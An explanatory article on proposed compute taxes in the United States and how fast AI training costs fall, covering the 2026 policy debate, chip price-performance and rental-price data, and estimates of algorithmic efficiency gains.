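# Compute Taxes and the Falling Cost of AI Training

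## What a compute tax is and why falling costs matter to it

A compute tax is a levy on the computing used for artificial intelligence (AI), or on a proxy for it, such as chips, data centres, electricity or the text a model generates. Economists and politicians in the United States began to discuss it widely in the spring of 2026, some as a source of public money and others as a way to slow AI down. Unlike a taxed good such as cigarettes, whose price changes little from one year to the next, the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability gets several times cheaper each year.

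### Training compute

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits a large body of data. "Compute" is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are simple arithmetic steps. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic in data centres. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the hardware is also used after training for inference, which is running the model each time a user sends it a query.

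Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, buy large amounts of compute because more compute has reliably produced better models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that massive growth in compute has driven AI progress since 2020, and estimates that several more tenfold increases would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Competition gives developers another reason to buy compute. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* presents a simple model in which whoever invests most in compute reaches a new ability first. In this model, cheaper training alone does not erode that lead, because the leader can also do more training with the same money.

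Suppose a developer has $150 million for a training run and a compute tax raises the price of compute by 50%. The money now buys a third less compute, the amount $100 million bought before. The developer can train a smaller model, wait for prices to fall, or find another $75 million to train the model as planned. The tax delays a given ability in the first two cases, but in the third it only raises money. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. It also depends on pass-through, the share of the tax that is added to the buyer's price instead of reducing the seller's margin.

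A compute tax also doesn't tax ideas directly. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of the large language models behind today's chatbots, argues that restricting hardware could slow AI meaningfully if new algorithms only help when more compute is available, but would do much less if they bring large gains on limited hardware.

### Effective compute

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls for two reasons. Hardware price-performance (the computing performance that one dollar of chip spending buys) improves, which lowers the price of each FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, as better methods reduce the number of FLOP required. The two gains multiply because the cost is the price per FLOP times the number of FLOP.

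If a model cost $60 million to train, chips that do twice the work per dollar would cut the cost of training an equally capable model to $30 million. Algorithms that are three times as efficient would cut it further, to $10 million. Effective compute combines both gains by multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a chosen base year. In this example, a dollar buys twice as many FLOP as before, and each does the work of three base-year FLOP, so a dollar buys six times as much effective compute.

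Heim and Pilz distinguish two consequences of falling training costs. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance takes less and less money, which lets smaller groups repeat what only the richest could do earlier. For example, one image classifier cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more and more performance. A compute tax works against both effects, so smaller groups wait longer for access and large developers get less performance from the same budget.

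### Percentages and fixed sums

Every tax has a base, which is what the authorities measure and tax. Legislators can tax it in two ways. One is an ad valorem tax, which is a percentage of the price. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a 10% tax on tokens, the fragments of words that AI companies bill their customers for. The company would owe 10 cents on a token priced at $1.

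A specific tax is a fixed amount per unit, like the few dollars that many American states collect on a pack of cigarettes. A specific tax on AI might be charged per chip or per FLOP. When the price of the unit falls, a specific tax becomes larger relative to that price, while an ad valorem tax, which is a percentage of the price, falls too.

Either kind of tax can be expressed as a rate, which is a percentage of the pre-tax price. A $5,000 tax on a $25,000 chip is a rate of 20%.

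### How the idea became a public debate

In 2017, Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots to compensate for the labour they displaced. The paper that supporters and critics of a similar tax on AI now cite is Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, published in January 2026. They ask how governments could raise money if machines took over most paid work, and they divide the future into two stages. In the first, human labour matters less and less in production, but humans are still the consumers. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing share of resources for their own ends.

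Korinek and Lockwood's central distinction is between taxing a stock and taxing a flow. Chips and data centres are a stock of capital, and a tax on owning them discourages investment, so Korinek and Lockwood keep it mainly for the second stage. The flow is what the stock produces, such as tokens or images. A tax on that output, charged to the final consumer, works like a sales tax, and they think it suits the first stage provided that businesses are exempt. Their reasoning goes back to a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which holds that a government that needs revenue should tax what people finally consume and leave the inputs to production untaxed. In a shorter companion article, *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

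For anyone who wants to slow frontier development, this advice has an odd consequence. A token tax that exempts business use does not touch the compute that a developer spends on training, and even for compute taxes Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting AI development. They are open about the reason. A footnote limits the paper to taxation as a means of raising revenue and sets aside its use for steering behaviour, including the use of taxes against social harms and existential risks. A later passage allows that taxes on compute or tokens could push firms towards technology that complements workers. (Korinek held an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic when the article appeared; an Economist text in Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* later placed him at the company.)

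Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate and long-standing advocate of a universal basic income, promoted a version of the idea on television in March. According to Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*, Yang argued that taxes discourage whatever they fall on, so a government worried about employment should stop taxing work and start taxing AI. He wanted the revenue to go directly to ordinary people. On 6 May, the Wall Street Journal ran an explainer, which the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative (2026) lists as *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* The Journal described one model in which data-centre operators pay and another in which businesses and consumers pay by the token, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Korinek told the Journal that the idea had moved from very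 select circles into the mainstream within about three months.

The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, saw a different purpose for the tax, calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation", as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026). Other economists in the same report were less enthusiastic. Pascual Restrepo of Yale objected that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford preferred to correct the existing tax code, under which a company that employs people pays more in total than one that uses machines.

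### The objections

Three replies make most of the case against a compute tax. One is *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published in June by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which raises four objections. First, AI could raise productivity, which is officially projected to grow by only 1.4% a year to 2035. Second, a tax in one country would send investment to others and do little to slow AI globally; Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates are already trying to attract data centres. Third, ITIF doubts that AI will reduce tax revenue. It estimates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before revenue fell. Fourth, it considers mass unemployment extremely unlikely.

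Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters of the tax into those who want to slow disruption and those who want to replace a shrinking tax base. In response to the first group, it argues that cigarette and carbon taxes exist to reduce something harmful, but computing is not a vice. It describes AI as a foundational technology and says a tax would also hold back its uses in medicine, translation and engineering. In response to the second group, it argues that nobody knows enough about a largely automated economy to rewrite the tax code for it now. Reason, a libertarian think tank, uses the steel comparison to answer the first group, but Korinek and Lockwood's paper does not support the comparison that far because it does not consider taxes meant to steer behaviour.

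Economist Brian Albrecht (2026) makes the fullest case against a compute tax in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He argues that compute is an input to almost everything, so taxing it raises costs all the way down the supply chain, and that it is capital, which standard theory says to leave untaxed. He adds that cheaper chips may benefit firms that never paid for them, in which case the right tax could even be a subsidy, though he doubts anyone could design one. He also argues that a legal definition of taxable compute would be either so narrow that firms could avoid the tax by relabelling or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. Compute spending is a small share of the economy, so raising substantial revenue would require very high rates, and the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of the rate. Firms could also move training runs to Canada or the Gulf.

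Albrecht does not deny that the tax would slow automation, and he says that someone who simply wants less AI may find it sensible. Most of these objections concern whether slowing AI is worthwhile, but relocation and the problem of definition bear on whether the tax would slow AI at all. Replying to Albrecht in *Compute Tax* (2026), Bayesian Investor answers the relocation objection by saying that data centres take years to move. This is a fair answer for existing data centres but a weaker one for those whose locations companies have yet to choose. None of the three critics asks how long the tax would remain a burden as the taxed computing gets cheaper.

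### Revenue and slowing

Much of the debate combines two aims, as when Representative Greg Casar, in The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs*, calls for a tax that would both slow job loss and pay for a jobs programme. In August Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on data centres that mainly handle AI work. Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) describes it as an attempt to offset the burdens data centres place on consumers. Bayesian Investor defends a temporary compute tax as a way to keep the government solvent through a sudden collapse in employment, and treats any slowing as a minor bonus.

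"Slowing" AI also has two senses. Johnson and Casar mean slowing its spread through workplaces, which depends largely on inference. The other sense is slowing the frontier, which means delaying the training of more capable models. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a tax on deployment for the first and a separate, progressive tax on the compute that companies use for research for the second.

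In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel observe that the goals of raising revenue and slowing AI "pull in opposite directions". A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably leaves AI largely unchanged. They add that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

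Revenue from an ad valorem tax is the rate multiplied by what developers spend, so falling costs reduce it only if developers respond by spending less. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that they may well spend more, while estimating that the compute needed for a given level of performance shrinks about threefold a year. When the price elasticity of demand is above one, a lower price increases total spending, and therefore revenue.

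Total spending is a poor measure of whether a compute tax is slowing AI development, because a developer that spends as much as ever, and pays the tax in full, can still reach last year's frontier at a fraction of last year's cost. A shrinking tax base is also ambiguous. Revenue falls when the tax works as a brake and developers train less, but it also falls when they need fewer FLOP to train the same model, which means the tax has become less effective at slowing them.

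A fixed rate may be a mistake for reasons unrelated to prices. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that a tax set for a world where AI replaces workers does large damage in one where AI complements them, and they would let the rate follow wages instead. For slowing frontier AI development, though, falling costs are the more basic problem, because it is unclear what a fixed tax still does when the taxed good gets several times cheaper each year.

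A 50% tax would initially raise the cost of training the $60 million model to $90 million. Once better chips and algorithms had made training it six times cheaper, it would cost $10 million without the tax and $15 million with it. The tax would still add half to the price, but a taxed developer would pay a quarter of what an untaxed one paid at the start.

Two measures describe the effect of a compute tax. The time to offset is how long the taxed price of effective compute takes to fall to the untaxed price on the day the tax began. The delay is how much later developers reach a given level of effective compute with the tax than without it. One online commenter guessed in 2022 that even a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months.

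## How fast AI chips have become cheaper

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that an average dollar of AI chip spending bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation, between early 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of headline statistics, still gave this figure in November 2026.

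A 49% annual gain in performance per dollar cuts the cost of a given level of performance by about a third a year, not by 49%. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much as it did a year ago, performance that cost $1 last year now costs $1 ÷ 1.49, or about 67 cents.

### How Epoch AI measured the gain

The data cover 24 chips from six companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia receives most of the spending. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides it by the total spent on them, so each chip counts in proportion to the money spent on it. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The average for all purchases was only about 2.3 times the H100's level because little of the spending went to the TPU.

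Performance here means the peak speed on the chip's specification sheet, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the multiplication makes two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation.

Epoch AI uses one representative purchase price per chip, drawn from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. The exception is the H100 line, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The 49% annual gain is in constant 2025 dollars. Without the inflation adjustment, it is 45%.

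The growth rate comes from fitting an exponential curve to 12 quarters and has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5 times from the first quarter to the last, so a cruder calculation using only those two quarters gives a lower rate, about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because performance per dollar stayed low through 2023 and early 2024 and then climbed steeply. With so few quarters, the choice of method changes the rate by several percentage points.

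As a rough check, *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5, which implies that compute per dollar grows by about 43% a year. This is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because the same institute produced all of these figures.

The estimate has several limits:

- Peak speed is not the speed that users get, which also depends on software, memory and the network between chips. A headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 gives an idea of the gap: the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. For that kind of work, peak speed understates progress.
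- Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. An outside buyer would probably pay more, so these chips look better value than they would on the open market.
- The price covers the chip or the module it sits on. It leaves out the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.
- Apart from the H100, every chip keeps the same price throughout, so later discounts and mark-ups don't appear.

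### A gain that came in spurts

The 49% is an average over two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Chips that companies bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those they bought in 2024.

The change came from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper, which includes the H100. Blackwell's share of spending rose from about 20% at the end of 2024 to almost 80% a year later, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The H100 itself got only about 7% cheaper each year, so almost all of the gain came from buyers switching to new chips. These cost more apiece, but their performance had risen faster than their price.

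The timing of a tax on chip purchases therefore matters a great deal. On the same quarterly figures, hardware gains alone would have taken about two years to cancel a 50% tax that began in early 2023, but about nine months to cancel one that began in mid-2024.

The spurt was also fading by the end of 2025. Average performance per dollar rose by only 2% or 3% between the third and fourth quarters, because most buyers had already switched. Another spurt would have to come from Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, or from a larger share of spending on cheaper chips like Google's.

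### Why older estimates were lower

Earlier estimates were usually between 30% and 40% a year. Epoch AI had previously found that, across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or about 33% growth a year. For 26 models that researchers had used to train well-known AI systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years, or about 40% a year, though the difference was not statistically significant. For the GPUs that offered the best value each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, or about 26% a year. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about 2.5 years and called anything under two years implausible. The new central estimate, 1.7 years, is below that limit, although its interval extends to 2.3 years.

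The difference arises partly because the older data end before the H100 and Blackwell, and partly because the older study measured speed on 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts a related Epoch AI dataset on the same basis, warns that modern training mostly uses numbers with fewer bits and runs faster than the chart suggests. Measuring only 32-bit speed therefore leaves out much of what chip designers have improved since the older study.

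The studies also treat buyers' choices differently. The older one gave every GPU model equal weight, however many units it sold. It suggested that the faster trend for AI chips might partly reflect laboratories choosing better GPUs, and it relied less on that trend because its aim was to measure technical progress. The 2026 estimate fully includes the effect of such choices. This approach is better for assessing a tax, because developers are slowed by the price of the chips they actually buy.

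The series also measure price differently. A third Epoch AI series divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight, so its price per GPU includes the cost of the server and its connections. It also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices. None of these choices is wrong, but they mean that 33% and 49% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that progress has sped up by half.

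### Rents rose in 2026

Many developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and for a while rents fell quickly. Cheah (2024) wrote in *$2 H100s* that an H100 rented for $8 an hour in 2023, when one was available, and for under $2 on seven resale markets by October 2024. Contract rents fell more slowly. The rent on a one-year H100 contract fell by roughly a quarter each year, from about $3 an hour in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

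SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the same one-year rent then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026, returning to its spring 2024 level. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against transactions. It also helps customers find chips to rent, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it. In early 2026 it found that short-term capacity was sold out for every type of GPU and that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

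Rents for newer chips rose more. In late October Asianet Newsable reported figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn, a company that tracks compute prices. Since January, rents had risen 160% for the H200 (a later Hopper chip), 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the increases at 143%, 111% and 54%. In both reports, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled. Rents for the A100, a chip from 2020, also rose, by 9% according to the Russian report.

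*Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data, a competitor of Ornn, recorded a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Silicon Data also recorded a rise for the H100 over the same period, from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3.

### Why the indexes disagree

Ornn's index tracks the spot market, where customers rent for immediate use, and ICE and Ornn describe it as the first built only from completed transactions. Silicon Data (2025) instead collects on-demand prices from many kinds of provider and adjusts them for location, network and cluster size. ICE wants to base futures contracts on Ornn's prices, and CME wants to do the same with Silicon Data's, but Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported in November that neither exchange had regulatory approval yet.

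The indexes can move in opposite directions. In the first quarter of 2026, Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23% below its January level while SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rent rose. SemiAnalysis's own composite index, which mixes posted prices with contract surveys and gives large cloud companies more weight, stayed at about $2.80 throughout. SemiAnalysis attributes this kind of stability to providers of on-demand chips, which rarely change their posted prices, so when demand surges, chips sell out before prices rise. The investor Tomasz Tunguz believes that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, but H100 prices in the first quarter didn't fit that pattern.

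By autumn the posted prices had moved too. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand rates by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, calculates the median posted price for each chip across dozens of providers. The latest reading is in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind it. The three compare as follows, in dollars per GPU-hour:

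| Source | Date (2026) | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius list price, in Asianet Newsable | 1 October | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Median posted price, in Sarı | early November | 3.92 | 4.61 | 7.99 | 9.32 |
| Implied price, in EconoTimes | 28 November | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 |

The last row is 25% below Sarı's median for the H100 but about 50% above it for the H200, so no simple correction would reconcile the two sets of prices. On a single day in November, Sarı found posted H200 prices from $2.09 to $13.78. It is much clearer that rents for recent chips rose than by how much. Sarı finds that rents for GPUs from before 2020 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

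### How chips can get cheaper while rents rise

A chip's purchase price covers several years of its work, while its hourly rent depends on how many such chips already exist and how many customers want them today.

Suppose an old chip costs $20,000 and does one unit of work an hour, while a new one costs $30,000 and does three. The purchase price per unit of hourly work has fallen by half, from $20,000 to $10,000. Now suppose a shortage raises the old chip's rent from $2 an hour to $3, and the new chip rents for $9. A company that buys chips gets twice as much capacity for its money as before, but a company that rents them pays 50% more for each unit of work, and the extra money goes to the chips' owners.

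The increase in the H100's rental price from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour likewise did not require the chip itself to cost more. An H100 rented out all year brings in about $14,900 at the lower rate and about $20,600 at the higher one, and Epoch AI's 2025 price for the chip is $26,000. The owner has to pay for the server, electricity and staff out of the rent.

Normally, cheaper new chips lower the rents of old ones, because nobody will pay more for an hour on an old chip than the same work would cost on a new one. Most of the industry expected this to happen to the H100 once Blackwell arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. H100 rents didn't fall this way because there were too few Blackwell chips to meet demand. At EconoTimes's November prices, a B200 costs 3.2 times as much per hour as an H100, so it is cheaper only for work it does more than 3.2 times as fast. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can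 still offer the best value for some training work.

### Memory, power and demand

Demand caused much of the shortage. SemiAnalysis attributes the demand mainly to AI agents, which use far more compute than a chatbot answering a single question, and to image and video generation. Memory chips and electricity were the main limits on supply.

AI servers need large amounts of memory, and three companies make most of it. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to be about four and five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. As a result, some operators delayed or cancelled data centres, which left fewer chips to rent. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that many cloud companies then raised the prices they charge AI developers.

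The memory shortage is also affecting the price of new chips. In August, Ford and King (2026) reported in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, citing unnamed sources, that servers with Nvidia chips, including Vera Rubin, would in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027. A 15% higher price for the same hardware reduces performance per dollar by 13%. In a year that would otherwise have brought a 49% gain, this would cut the gain to about 30%. Epoch AI's series would not show such an increase yet, because it ends in 2025 and leaves out the rest of the server.

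Power affects rents more slowly. A chip adds to supply only once it has a building and an electricity connection, and *Trends in AI* puts the construction time of the largest data centres at about two years. The Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which tracks rents in China, calls power infrastructure a key constraint there in *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider raised its H100 rent partly because its data-centre costs had gone up. Nobody has measured how much of the global rise in rents comes from memory, power or demand.

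Some signs suggest that the market expects compute prices to fall. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses the claim that compute is "backwardated", meaning that it costs more now than for later delivery. The Chinese quotes fit this, since a five-year H100 lease costs slightly less per month than a one-year lease. But some customers in SemiAnalysis's survey renewed H100 contracts for as long as four years, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected rents to collapse soon.

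### The rate to assume

For a tax on frontier training, the purchase price is the better guide. The largest developers own their chips or lease them for four or five years, so a rise in hourly rents affects them late and only partly. A reasonable assumption is that performance per dollar of chip purchases rises by 30% to 65% a year, with about 50% as the central figure. The cost of a given amount of computing then falls by between a quarter and two fifths each year, most likely by about a third. The 65% comes from Epoch AI's interval, and the 30% is slightly below that interval to allow for the older trend and the coming increase in server prices. The range describes an average over several years, and the gain in any single year could be as low as 6% or as high as 100%.

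Rents have no comparable trend. While the shortage lasts, it is safer to assume they won't fall. Once the shortage ends, they could fall much faster than a third a year, as H100 rents did between 2023 and 2024. Scarcity also affects who ends up paying a tax.

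## How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster than hardware. Published central estimates of the annual gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold, compared with about 1.5-fold for chips. The range is wide partly because researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform given the compute used to train them, whereas chips have prices and specification sheets.

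Researchers use "algorithms" loosely to cover everything other than more compute that improves a model, including network design, the training procedure, and the choice and cleaning of training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better data.

### Fitting performance to compute and date

An early approach was to retrain older and newer models and compare them. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI objected that the result depends on the chosen level of performance. Early models can reach an easy level with a little more compute, which makes algorithms seem unimportant,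 but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard level, which makes algorithms seem responsible for almost all the progress.

In later studies, researchers instead fit an equation that predicts a model's performance from its compute and release date, using many models for which all three are known. They then use the equation to estimate how much less compute a later model needs for the same performance.

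Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters N (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of training text D:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the release year, so a newer model counts as larger than an older one of the same size. The best-fitting growth rates give the rate of progress.

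The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. On updated data, the interval widens to 1.5 to 64.

The equation treats all developers as equally efficient at a given date. One of the study's authors, writing for Epoch AI, now calls that clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the error could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main training run. Since then, developers have put far more effort into post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow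 instructions or reason step by step.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, last only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything correctly. That makes it hard to follow progress over a longer period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their equation relates a model's score to the difference between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

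score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the sets of tests overlap, the equation can place two models on the scale even if nobody ran them on the same benchmark.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

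The slope k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's openly available Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe stays the same and only the size changes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants only last year's capability can therefore lower the natural log of training compute, log F, by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which cuts compute by a factor of about 6.

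The interval runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The estimate of k depends on three families of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

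### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

A simpler method avoids most of these assumptions. The analyst chooses a score, finds the model that has reached it with the least compute at each date, and draws a line through those models. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median reduction in required compute across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

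The individual results vary widely. Compute needs fell by a factor of 2 a year at an index score of 50 and by a factor of 30,000 a year at a score of 45. Both trend lines cover only months and include only a handful of models. A critic replying to Scher suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 accounted for the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

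Other weaknesses are harder to remove. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. Scher expected the compute needed to fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic disagreed mainly with the method and forecast a similar fall, by a factor of about 13.

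### Separating shared gains from private ones

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) addresses the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. It analyzes the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. A regression attributes differences in score to compute, release period, developer and factors specific to each model.

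Gains shared by all developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over the whole sample, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. The total looks far below the other estimates because the midpoints of the first and last periods are only about 1.6 years apart.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Part of that lead may come from Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained heavily on text generated by other AI models, because the compute used to generate that text isn't counted. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

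The compute required fell most steeply for modest abilities. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses. The compute required for that score fell 50-fold over the sample among ten major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

| Study | Data | Method | Gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
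| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend | About 3× a year | 1.8–6.3×; 1.5–64× on updated data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Common capability scale, fitted to compute and date | 6× a year | 1–50× |
| Scher | Models from 2023–2025, one index | Line through the cheapest model at each score | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) a year | 2–200× around an overall guess of 20× |
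| Mertens and colleagues, shared gains | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Regression on compute, period and developer | 7.5× in total, about 3.5× a year | – |
| Mertens and colleagues, modest score | Same models | Smallest model to reach 15% | 50× in total (major developers); almost 8,000× (all) | – |

### Catching up is faster than leading

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reproduce an ability that a frontier model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms at a given amount of compute. Scher points out that catch-up progress is easy to observe, since the models that need less compute exist. Measuring frontier progress requires a counterfactual, such as how well a developer using 2012 methods would have done with today's compute, which researchers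 can only extrapolate from scaling laws.

Catch-up is usually faster because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. But a developer had to train BERT first, and the usual count of compute leaves that training out. Followers also know that the ability is achievable, and often know roughly how the leader achieved it.

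The Secret Sauce data show the difference within one set of models. The sample covers just over two years, so the 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls work out to very roughly 6 and 60 times a year. Small developers reproducing a modest ability therefore produce a rate like Scher's highest figure. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to scale. The training compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of almost 5,000, far more than the shared gain of 7.5.

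A developer that wants to build the world's most capable model has no better one to imitate, so the slower frontier rate applies to it. Catch-up rates apply to everyone behind it, including companies that a tax might price out of training for a while.

### Some gains appear only at large scale

Most of these methods also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 and measuring how much compute each innovation saved. The 2024 scaling-law study had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient over that period.

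Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues judged from the literature that everything they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. The combined gain is therefore less than 100 times, out of the 22,000, or at most about 1.5 times a year over eleven years.

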